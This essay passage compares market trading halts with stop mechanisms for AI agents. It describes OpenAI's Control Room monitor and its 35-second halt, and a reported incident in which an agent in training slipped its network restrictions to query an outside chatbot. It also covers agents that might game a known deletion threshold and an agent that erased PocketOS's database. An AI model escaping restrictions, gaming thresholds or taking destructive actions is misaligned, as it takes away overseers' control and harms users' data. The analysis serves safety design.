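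A market-wide halt stops everyone, including people making sensible trades. If the shop loses 0.5 for each minute an agent is stopped, stopping 20 agents for 15 minutes loses it 150. Stopping only the agent that caused the alarm would lose it 7.5. The larger halt is worthwhile when all the agents may share a fault, for instance because they read the same corrupted address list. Otherwise it mostly delays good work.

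A market can also reopen without anybody deciding whether the earlier trades were mistakes. Buyers and sellers find a new price, which is what the halt was meant to produce. Other people's offers can't reveal the right address for a parcel, so somebody has to check it before the agent continues. Claude Code's auto mode similarly brings in the user after repeated blocks.

The magnet effect may not apply to agents either. Traders rush because a halt can lose them money, and an agent has no money of its own to lose. But developers train agents to finish tasks, and some agents break rules when following them would cause delay. An agent that knew all deletions would stop after the fiftieth might hurry to make the most important ones first, or combine many deletions in one command. Evidence from markets can't show whether agents do this, but developers could test it by telling some agents about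 the threshold and comparing them with agents that don't know.

People who want to misuse an agent are more likely to anticipate a threshold. An attacker who knows that 50 deletions trigger a pause can stop at 49. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder, and about half of the EU exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined do not publish theirs. But secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to prepare for a pause. The researchers found no clear evidence about whether secret or published thresholds work better in markets.

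### Stopping one job within 35 seconds

OpenAI has built an automatic stop that applies to one job at a time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research, including those it is training or testing as agents, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys the 'Control Room' control system"), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Another model monitors the job's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either raises an alarm or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model refuses if the job no longer has permission. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions.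 OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how much a working automatic stop could matter. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

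The agent therefore had access for about 162 minutes. If a 35-second stop had followed the employee's acknowledgement, the agent would have had access for less than 16 minutes, including 12 before anyone knew. An instantaneous stop would shorten that by only another half-minute, so faster detection would then help more than a faster stop.

After the incident, OpenAI also paused all training and testing of its most capable models. This was closer to a market-wide halt, because it stopped jobs that had shown no problem. Those jobs might have had the same gap in their restrictions, and a shared fault like that justifies stopping everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

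If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, it stops all the jobs it covers. A fault can therefore interrupt a lot of good work, but it can't leave a dangerous job running unnoticed. Such interruptions are easier to accept in research, where most jobs can resume later, than when an agent is in the middle of an urgent repair. The September failure is also a reason to practise. US exchanges take part in circuit breaker tests at least twice a year, although real halts are very rare.

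Even a stop that works every time comes too late for some actions. An AI agent erased PocketOS's database in nine seconds. A 35-second stop could have prevented it from deleting something else afterward, but only a hold before the command ran could have protected that database.
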